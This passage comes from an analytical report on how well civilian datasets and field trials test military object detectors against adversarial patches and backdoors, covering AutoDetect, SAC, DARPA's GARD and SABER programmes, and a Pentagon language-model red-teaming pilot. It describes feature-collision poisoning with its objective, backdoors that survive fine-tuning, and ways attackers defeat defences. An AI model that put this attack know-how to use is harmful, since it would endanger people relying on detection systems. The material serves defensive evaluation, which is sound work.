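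The evidence is thinner for the threshold, which affects how many false alarms a user would get and rests on only 99 images for MilCivVeh. An image of 320 by 320 pixels contains 296 × 296 = 87,616 overlapping slices, and one bad slice is enough to flag the whole image. A threshold at the 95th percentile of slices could therefore flag far more than 5% of clean images. On VOC2007, the accuracy at this threshold was 95%, so the method flagged at most 10% of the clean images. Liezenga and colleagues give no such figure for MilCivVeh.

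### Would a civilian test have picked the right defence?

Someone testing only on COCO would have picked AutoDetect, which came first on all three datasets, but would have badly underestimated PAD. On COCO, PAD was no better than PaDiM and not much better than chance. On MilCivVeh, PAD nearly matched AutoDetect, while PaDiM was almost useless.

The two leading methods also differ on which dataset is hardest, with AutoDetect scoring its lowest on MilCivVeh and PAD its highest. A tester therefore can't predict a military AUROC by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 0.02, from the civilian one. PAD may do better on MilCivVeh because the scenes are simpler than, say, a crowded kitchen, where many things look out of place beside their neighbours.

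Liezenga and colleagues didn't complete the tests on military images for three more methods from industrial inspection (CFA, EfficientAD and PatchCore) because each had an AUROC of about 0.5 on COCO. They think PatchCore failed because COCO's scenes are too varied for it. If so, it might have done better on MilCivVeh, which is less varied. It probably wouldn't have beaten AutoDetect, but PAD's results show that a poor score on COCO isn't a safe reason to drop a method.

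AutoDetect's lower score on MilCivVeh might be due to chance. If the test set had 150 images, the margin of error would be about ±0.03, and AutoDetect's score of 0.965 on COCO would fall within it. However, AutoDetect also did worst on MilCivVeh for most other patch sizes, with all three patterns tested. Those tests reused the same images, so they aren't independent, but a real difference seems likely.

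Foliage could be one cause. Braunegg and colleagues had already used an autoencoder trained on COCO to find the printed patches in their photographs. It worked well, but it raised false alarms on foliage and similar fine textures, which are hard to reconstruct. Military vehicles often stand among trees or under camouflage nets, so this weakness would matter more in military scenes than in most civilian ones.

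### What happens with small patches?

AutoDetect fails on them, even on COCO. The table shows AutoDetect's AUROC for the colourful patch at different widths, first with the standard slices and then with slices as wide as the patch.

| Patch width (pixels) | Share of a standard slice that the patch can cover | AUROC, 25-pixel slices | AUROC, matching slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 0.503 | 0.632 |
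| 15 | 36% | 0.527 | 0.831 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.802 | 0.913 |
| 25 | 100% | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 30 | 100% | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| 35 | 100% | 0.952 | 0.982 |
| 40 | 100% | 0.951 | 0.986 |

When a patch covers only 16% of a slice, the well-rebuilt pixels around it lower the average error. The headline scores come from the favourable case in which the slice and patch have the same width. A real defender doesn't know the patch's width and, since the method is fast, could run it with several slice sizes, but each extra run would add false alarms.

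Liezenga and colleagues suspect that such small patches couldn't poison a detector anyway. That is doubtful, because Chan and colleagues' object generation attack worked with a trigger nine pixels wide. The images may have had different resolutions, though, so the widths aren't strictly comparable. One would also expect patches to be small in drone images. If a tank is 40 pixels long, a patch a quarter of its length is 10 pixels wide. This problem is easy to miss in MilCivVeh, because most of its images show large vehicles from the ground.

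Detection also depended on the patch's pattern. A chessboard was easiest to detect and a picture of a banana with a white border was hardest, apparently because the border reduces the contrast. An attacker who knew about AutoDetect could therefore choose a low-contrast patch. The experiment didn't test this or check whether deleting the flagged images removes a backdoor, and it used only digitally inserted patches. Liezenga and colleagues suggest trying the method on an existing set of physical patches, even a civilian one, and APRICOT would be an obvious choice.

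### What have defence programmes used?

The best-known American programme on this problem, DARPA's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), also relied largely on civilian data. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, GARD looked for defences against broad categories of attack because existing ones tended to stop only particular attacks. Its researchers built Armory, a testbed that runs attacks and defences under repeatable conditions. DARPA (2021) released Armory to the public along with APRICOT and a set of deliberately flawed defences from Google that researchers can use to practise finding faults. Bruce Draper, who led the programme, hoped that openness would improve defences as it had improved cryptography.

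*Scenarios*, the documentation for the Armory testbed, lists datasets of traffic signs, speech recordings, video clips and street scenes, but none of military targets. The closest matches are xView's overhead images, simulated overhead scenes from CARLA, and So2Sat, which pairs radar with optical satellite images but labels them only by type of land. For backdoors in object detectors, Armory runs all four of Chan and colleagues' attacks on "Minicoco", presumably a smaller version of COCO.

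Armed forces could copy the design of DAPRICOT, a successor to APRICOT. It has over 1,000 photographs of green panels instead of finished patches, taken in 15 scenes from three distances and three heights. It also records the lighting, so a tester can insert any patch afterwards and make it look printed. A drone crew could film green panels on a few trucks once, and testers could then try hundreds of patches on the footage.

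Civilian datasets can have restrictions too. Armory's *Dataset Licensing* lists xView under a non-commercial licence, so a company that wants to tune a product on it should ask a lawyer. APRICOT's Apache licence allows commercial use.

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. By then DARPA had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek of DARPA said the tools could then be customised for military needs. It makes sense for researchers to develop a method in public on civilian data, and for people with access to secret images to repeat the tests on those. But the article contains no results from such tests, so it doesn't show how well the defences work on military data.

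### Do defences work as well from above?

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), a GARD-funded study, partly answers this question because it tested the same attack and defences on 1,000 everyday photographs from COCO and 1,000 overhead images from xView. Its own defence, SAC, trains a network to find patches and then blacks them out. The other defences compress the image as a JPEG, blur it, smooth areas of sharp contrast, or train the detector on attacked images ("adversarial training").

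The table gives the mAP with a patch 100 pixels wide in each image. The share of the loss that a defence restores is:

share restored = (mAP with defence − mAP without) ÷ (mAP on clean images − mAP without)

| Defence | COCO: mAP (%) | COCO: loss restored (%) | xView: mAP (%) | xView: loss restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 49.0 | — | 27.2 | — |
| Attack, no defence | 14.4 | — | 5.3 | — |
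| Adversarial training | 18.6 | 12 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Contrast smoothing | 35.2 | 60 | 9.8 | 21 |
| JPEG compression | 37.2 | 66 | 15.9 | 48 |
| Blurring | 38.1 | 68 | 12.4 | 32 |
| SAC | 45.0 | 88 | 23.2 | 82 |

The defences rank in nearly the same order on both datasets, with only blurring and JPEG compression swapping places. COCO was therefore useful for choosing a defence, but poor for predicting how much the simpler ones would help. Blurring restored two thirds of the loss on COCO but only a third on xView, probably because it also wipes out vehicles only a few pixels wide. Even without an attack, blurring lowered performance by 5.4 points on xView and 3.0 on COCO.

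JPEG compression was also a weak defence on both datasets when the attacker knew about it and adjusted the patch. mAP fell to 18.0% on COCO and 8.3% on xView, only about three points better than with no defence. This kind of attack barely affected SAC. A military developer has good reason to try other defences before using scarce data to test one that does this badly on civilian images.

SAC had plenty of the right kind of training data, which makes its success less reassuring for military users. Liu, Levine and colleagues made 55,000 attacked images from each dataset's own training images and trained a separate patch finder on each set. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a patch finder trained on COCO would work on xView, and a military user with few images would have to rely on that kind of transfer. The only hint about such transfer comes from APRICOT, where a detector adversarially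 trained on COCO did slightly worse on the printed patches than an undefended one. But the test had only 138 photographs, and the undefended detector's ASR of 7.97% amounts to 11 of them, so the slight difference is weak evidence.

### Why is civilian data a poor guide to the size of the risk?

Suppose the company with the tank detector wants to tell its customer how often an opponent's patch would hide a tank. An estimate from civilian images can be too high or too low.

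The classes a detector is trained to detect can alone change the measured success of an attack. When Braunegg and colleagues counted a false detection of any object on a patch as a success, digital patches succeeded in 65% to 77% of cases, depending on the detector. Many of these detections were kites on square patches and doughnuts on round ones, because the detectors responded to the shapes and bright colours. A detector trained to detect only tanks, trucks and cars can't report a kite. It might ignore the patch, in which case the civilian figure would overstate the attack's success against a military system. It might also report a truck, which would be a more serious error in a military system than reporting a doughnut.

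Civilian figures probably overstate how well many patches would work on military images, because of the patches' size in the image and the camera's viewpoint. In drone images where each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, an APRICOT patch would be fewer than five pixels wide and its pattern would disappear. But an opponent can print a bigger one. The xView results also suggest that overhead detectors can be more vulnerable to patches, since the 100-pixel patch removed 81% of the detector's mAP on xView and 71% on COCO. Some of that difference may come from patch size, because xView's images are only 300 to 500 pixels wide and the same patch fills more of the picture.

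Civilian attackers are also a poor model of military ones. An army can spend months on a patch and may be able to optimize it against the detector from a captured drone, which would raise the success rate. But the patch would be less effective if crews had to attach it to a muddy vehicle without knowing where a drone will see it from.

Even two civilian datasets can produce different results. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests the same patches on COCO and on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs with simpler backgrounds. The patches generally worked better on INRIA. A tester would have to guess which dataset better represents soldiers in an open field.

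Results also vary with the choice of attack. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021), one type of patch lowered a detector's mAP from 28.4% to 7.6%, while another of the same size lowered it only to 17.3%. Both figures come from the same dataset, though from only 100 test images. Because results vary this much even on civilian data, a risk assessment shouldn't use a single civilian success rate as an estimate for a military system. More recent work hasn't settled the matter for aerial images, and in 2026 Woo and Lee still described attacks on overhead detectors as relatively underexplored.

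Civilian results can still help to plan a military test. If an attack works on COCO, xView and a few hundred military images, the company should take it seriously even without a precise success rate. If the results differ across the three, the company knows where to spend money on better data.

### What if the poison comes from the civilian data?

Attackers can also reach a military model through civilian data, since developers increasingly build on public datasets and pretrained models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that dataset creators invite in the outsiders that traditional computer security tries to keep out. An attacker can put altered images on the web and wait for someone's software to collect them. This can happen to military collections too, since MilCivVeh's images come from the web.

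How much the attacker controls depends on who writes the labels. If a dataset takes its labels from captions on web pages, the attacker can supply both the picture and a false caption. If annotators draw boxes by hand, as they did for COCO, the attacker controls only the picture, unless the attacker bribes an annotator or publishes an altered copy of the whole dataset. Developers can detect an altered copy by comparing its checksums with the original's, but this doesn't help if the original was already poisoned.

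Some attacks work even when every label is correct. Goldblum and colleagues describe feature collision, in which the attacker alters a photograph x so that a network's internal description of it, f(x), resembles that of a chosen target image. The attacker looks for the x that minimises:

‖f(x) − f(target)‖² + β × ‖x − original‖²

The first part makes the network treat the photograph like the target, and the second keeps it looking like the original. β sets the balance between them. In the tank example, the original would be a photograph of a truck and the target a particular picture of a tank. An annotator would correctly label the altered photograph "truck". A model trained on enough such photographs may classify the target as a truck.

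The attacker needs to know f, which is easier if the company starts from a public pretrained model, because the attacker can download the same model and use it to compute the photographs. Attackers who don't know which model the company uses can collect the popular ones and design photographs that work on all of them. These attacks often fail when the attacker has to guess the model's design and training settings. They also target one known image, and nobody can predict exactly how a tank will look to a drone next year. A backdoor with a visible trigger seems more practical for a military attacker.

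Such a backdoor can also come with a pretrained model and, as Goldblum and colleagues note, persist after further training on clean data. In Chan and colleagues' tests, object generation backdoors survived this retraining far better than global misclassification backdoors.

For this threat, a civilian dataset isn't a stand-in, because it is the very thing that the attacker would poison. Testers can therefore study it realistically without much military data:

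1. Put a backdoor into a copy of COCO and train a detector on it.
2. Train the detector further on clean military images, as a real developer would. MilCivVeh would do for a start.
3. Add the trigger to the military test images and measure the ASR.
4. Repeat all of this with a clean copy of COCO as the control.

The result could differ from Chan and colleagues' because a military developer also changes the classes. COCO has no tanks, so the developer replaces the part of the network that classifies objects and trains a new one. A backdoor that makes the detector label every object as a person might then stop working, because the new classes may not include "person". A backdoor that makes the detector miss vehicles could survive, because it may affect the earlier layers, which the developer keeps. A few hundred military images would be enough to test whether a backdoor survives, as long as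 the effect is large.

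## Can tests on real systems make up for missing datasets?

A trial on a complete system doesn't need a dataset of military images, because the system's own sensors supply the data. Testers drive or fly the system through real terrain, attack it and record whether it still does its job. This can show whether an attack matters in practice, but each trial produces few results, which armed forces often keep secret.

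The main public example of testing on real systems is DARPA's 24-month SABER programme. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested attacks under controlled conditions and haven't demonstrated them in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". RAND's patch trial in the Californian desert came closer to operational conditions than most, but it used a Jeep and the researchers' own detectors.

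DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve. That is probably about right for a single patch, which seldom works better outdoors than in the laboratory. But an opponent can combine methods, for example by putting up patches and interfering with the sensors, and few laboratory studies have tested such combinations.

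### Which systems does SABER attack?

SABER consists of two exercises, each on a system that armed forces could deploy within one to three years. The table is based on *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's presentation to bidders.

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
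| Task | Cross difficult terrain to reach a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and a vegetation index | Optical, possibly thermal |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed |

The company in the tank example would learn very little from the first exercise. The vehicle uses AI to judge where it can drive, and an attack that slows it down may not show whether a patch hides a tank. The drone is a closer match because a reconnaissance or strike mission normally involves finding something.

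### Who carries out the attacks?

A red team is a group authorized to imitate an opponent's attacks. In SABER, companies develop the attack techniques and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates their effects. "Blue teams" provide the vehicles and drones. This arrangement is practical, but the government team judges its own attacks, so separate evaluators would make the results more convincing.

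Each exercise has four experiments over nine months, each lasting at least a week. The first uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. The red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says the agency will vary how much the team knows about the system, from full access to almost none. This could show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge that an opponent may not have.

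Three contracts were public by May 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, lists a $3,888,370 award to BAE Systems on 1 February. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

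The total is about $12.6 million, or $1.6 million for each of the eight planned experiments. Much of the money pays for development between experiments, but the total excludes the cost of the vehicles and the government team. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, and Kitware's contract runs until spring 2028, so the programme may be far from finished. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

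### How does DARPA score the red team?

DARPA's score, R, combines the damage an attack does with the time and money it takes:

R = 1 ÷ (θ₁ × P + θ₂ × T + θ₃ × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to a common range, and the three weights θ add up to one. The red team should raise R to 10%, 20% and finally 40% above the baseline.

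Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 10 to 6 metres per second, so that P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is about 1.88. If the team then halves the time it needs, R rises by 18.5% to 2.22, almost enough for the second target, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. A tester who wants to know how vulnerable the vehicle is would therefore need P on its own.

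The published formula also uses mismatched measures for the drone. Bastian lists the mission failure rate under attack but the success rate under normal conditions. Dividing the first by the second would make P larger, and R smaller, as the attack became more effective. Using the success rate both times would fix this, and DARPA may have done so by now.

### What does a complete system add?

Testing a real system exposes its sensors to what an opponent can put in front of them, along with glare, bad weather and awkward angles. The system may have several kinds of sensor. A printed pattern that fools a camera may do nothing to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so a vehicle that combines the two might avoid an obstacle that its camera misses. DARPA has told bidders to consider effects on more than one sensor.

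A trial also measures what happens after the detector makes an error. If a patch hides a tank in 80% of frames, the detector still finds it in six frames each second of a 30-frame-per-second video, which may be enough for software that tracks objects between frames. But a few errors at the wrong moment can send a drone towards a decoy. The attack success rate per image can therefore overstate or understate an attack's effect on the mission.

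Tests on real systems can also include the human operator. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a trial at Fort Knox in which DARPA's self-driving vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve any engagement. That person may notice that a "tank" is a painted board, but may stop looking carefully after fifty false alarms. SABER's red team will be judged partly on how its attacks affect a human supervisor's decisions, which no test on stored images can measure.

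Trials can include data poisoning, because SABER's exercises have a working pipeline for retraining the models. The red team could alter the terrain that a vehicle records and see whether the altered recordings end up in the training data. One bidder asked whether the blue team would be certain to retrain on such recordings. DARPA gave no guarantee but said it would test poisoned data pipelines. Real attackers have no guarantee either, so this is a realistic test of whether poisoned data gets into training. The exercises are poorly suited to measuring how many poisoned images an attack needs, because that would require retraining dozens of models.

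### What do 30 failed attacks prove?

Suppose the red team attacks a drone on 30 missions and never succeeds. By the same reasoning as for stored images, the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

An attack that stops one drone in twenty would have about a one in five chance of going unnoticed in a test of 30 missions. If only 15 of those missions took place at night and the attack failed on all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate at night would be about 18%.

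Even these figures assume that the team repeated the same attack under comparable conditions. A good red team changes its approach whenever something fails, and thirty different attacks that each failed once show very little about any one of them. The results also depend on the team's skill, and an opponent with more time might succeed where the team failed.

Partial effects are also hard to detect. Missions fail for ordinary reasons, such as wind or a flat battery, so testers need control flights without an attack. Suppose 24 of 30 control missions succeed, compared with 18 of 30 missions under attack. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23, so chance could explain it. Speed is more informative than success or failure, because a vehicle can reach its goal but arrive late. The ground exercise may therefore need fewer runs to show an effect.

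One clearly successful attack is much more informative than 30 failed ones. If an adversarial patch makes a drone abandon its target, and the same drone completes the mission without the patch, the owner has a problem to investigate, however often the attack works.

### Can a trial find a hidden backdoor?

Tests on a real system usually can't find a backdoor because, as with tests on stored images, the testers don't know what triggers it. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force by the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, calls it "intractable to test against all possible triggers".

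Knowing where the training data came from would help narrow the search, but trial teams often don't have that history. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods for testing AI don't suit defence programmes because the developers and the government's testers belong to separate organisations. The testers may get a finished vehicle without the images, labels and pretrained models used to develop its AI.

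The National Academies suggest adding a monitor that checks the AI's performance during use and responds if it drops. Testers can plant a backdoor of their own, trigger it and see whether the monitor responds. This is a sensible use of a trial, but the monitor needs independent information about the scene, because a detector that misses a tank gives the same output as it would for an empty road. A second sensor or a person might catch the error.

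### Can testers reuse the recordings?

Researchers can reuse some of the data from tests on real systems. A drone that flies a fixed route over vehicles with and without adversarial patches produces the kind of images that public datasets lack, and another team could later run a new detector on them. But if the patches were designed to fool the original detector, the new one might look safer than it is.

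Recordings of a self-driving vehicle are less useful, because what its camera records depends on how it drives. If the original vehicle turned left at a patch, the recording doesn't show what the camera would have captured if a different model had turned right. Researchers can still use the recording to test whether a model identifies the terrain correctly, but not whether the vehicle would have reached its goal with a different model.

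Testers also have to plan for reuse from the start. They should save the raw sensor data, because the processed output is tied to one model. They should record the model's version, the position of every patch, the light and the weather, and fly matching runs without patches. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the summary of the same report, recommends making data collection and curation part of AI testing. This seems good value, since the expensive part of a test is getting people, vehicles and aircraft to the site.

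DARPA's off-road driving programme, RACER, is a precedent. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) describes RACER's output as algorithms, datasets and neural networks that others can use on their own vehicles. However, RACER wasn't a security programme, and companies have a commercial interest in its results.

SABER's recordings will be harder to share. Participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance, and DARPA has to approve any publication. Secrecy is reasonable for weaknesses in systems that soldiers may soon depend on, but DARPA could still publish the number of runs and successes for each level of access, without naming the system or describing the attack. If DARPA had also tested the attacks on stored images beforehand, publishing both sets of results would let outsiders see how well such tests predict results in the field.

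### What came of the Pentagon's language-model exercise?

The US defence department has tried at least once to turn red-teaming of language models into reusable data. In autumn 2024, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts test three models for faults in two uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) reports more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. An earlier exercise, in spring 2024, offered a financial bounty, according to the official announcement reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

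Officials promised that the work would produce benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools, and a playbook for other parts of the department. The department does not appear to have released the datasets. It also withheld the names of the three models and gave almost no examples of the faults. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 800 findings without knowing how many attempts the participants made.

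Language-model tests ought to be easier to share than drone footage. Testers can easily give the same prompts to another model, and participants were told to invent their cases, so patient privacy shouldn't be an obstacle. If the department is concerned that vendors could tune their models to the prompts, it could publish a sample and withhold the rest.

Civilian exercises show that more openness is possible. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses the design and findings of three public red-teaming exercises, including one whose US government partner remains unnamed. None of these exercises directly helps with testing a tank detector, but the Pentagon exercise is a reason not to count a promised dataset as available.

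### Has the Air Force followed the National Academies' advice?

The National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force tested AI largely through improvised procedures. They recommended giving a senior official the authority to change this across the service, and researching how much ordinary performance a system loses when developers make it more resistant to attack. They also wanted red teams to study both opponents who break into the computers and opponents who have to rely on camouflage and deception because they can't break in.

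Some of their reasoning supports trials over more work on stored data. They judged the benchmark datasets in existing research "inadequate for simulating operational attacks" and warned that defences built against known attacks don't stop new ones. They also thought that attacks requiring full access to a model were unlikely to be practical against a well-protected Air Force system. But they acknowledged in the same chapter that an attacker can develop an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it, as researchers later did in the radar experiments with synthetic data. Good computer security therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

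Progress since then is difficult to judge. SABER addresses the call for realistic red-teaming, but when it began in 2025, DARPA still found no well-developed capability for such tests anywhere in the defence department. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the department to set up a shared benchmark repository and to red-team systems before deployment. It describes the existing efforts as pilots. It isn't clear whether the Air Force has appointed the senior official.

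SABER also won't automatically change how the Air Force tests its systems, because DARPA develops methods and relies on other organisations to adopt them. DARPA's list of intended users includes the Pentagon's operational test office, an Army office for training and test equipment, and US Cyber Command. No Air Force organisation is on the list, though DARPA says it is incomplete.
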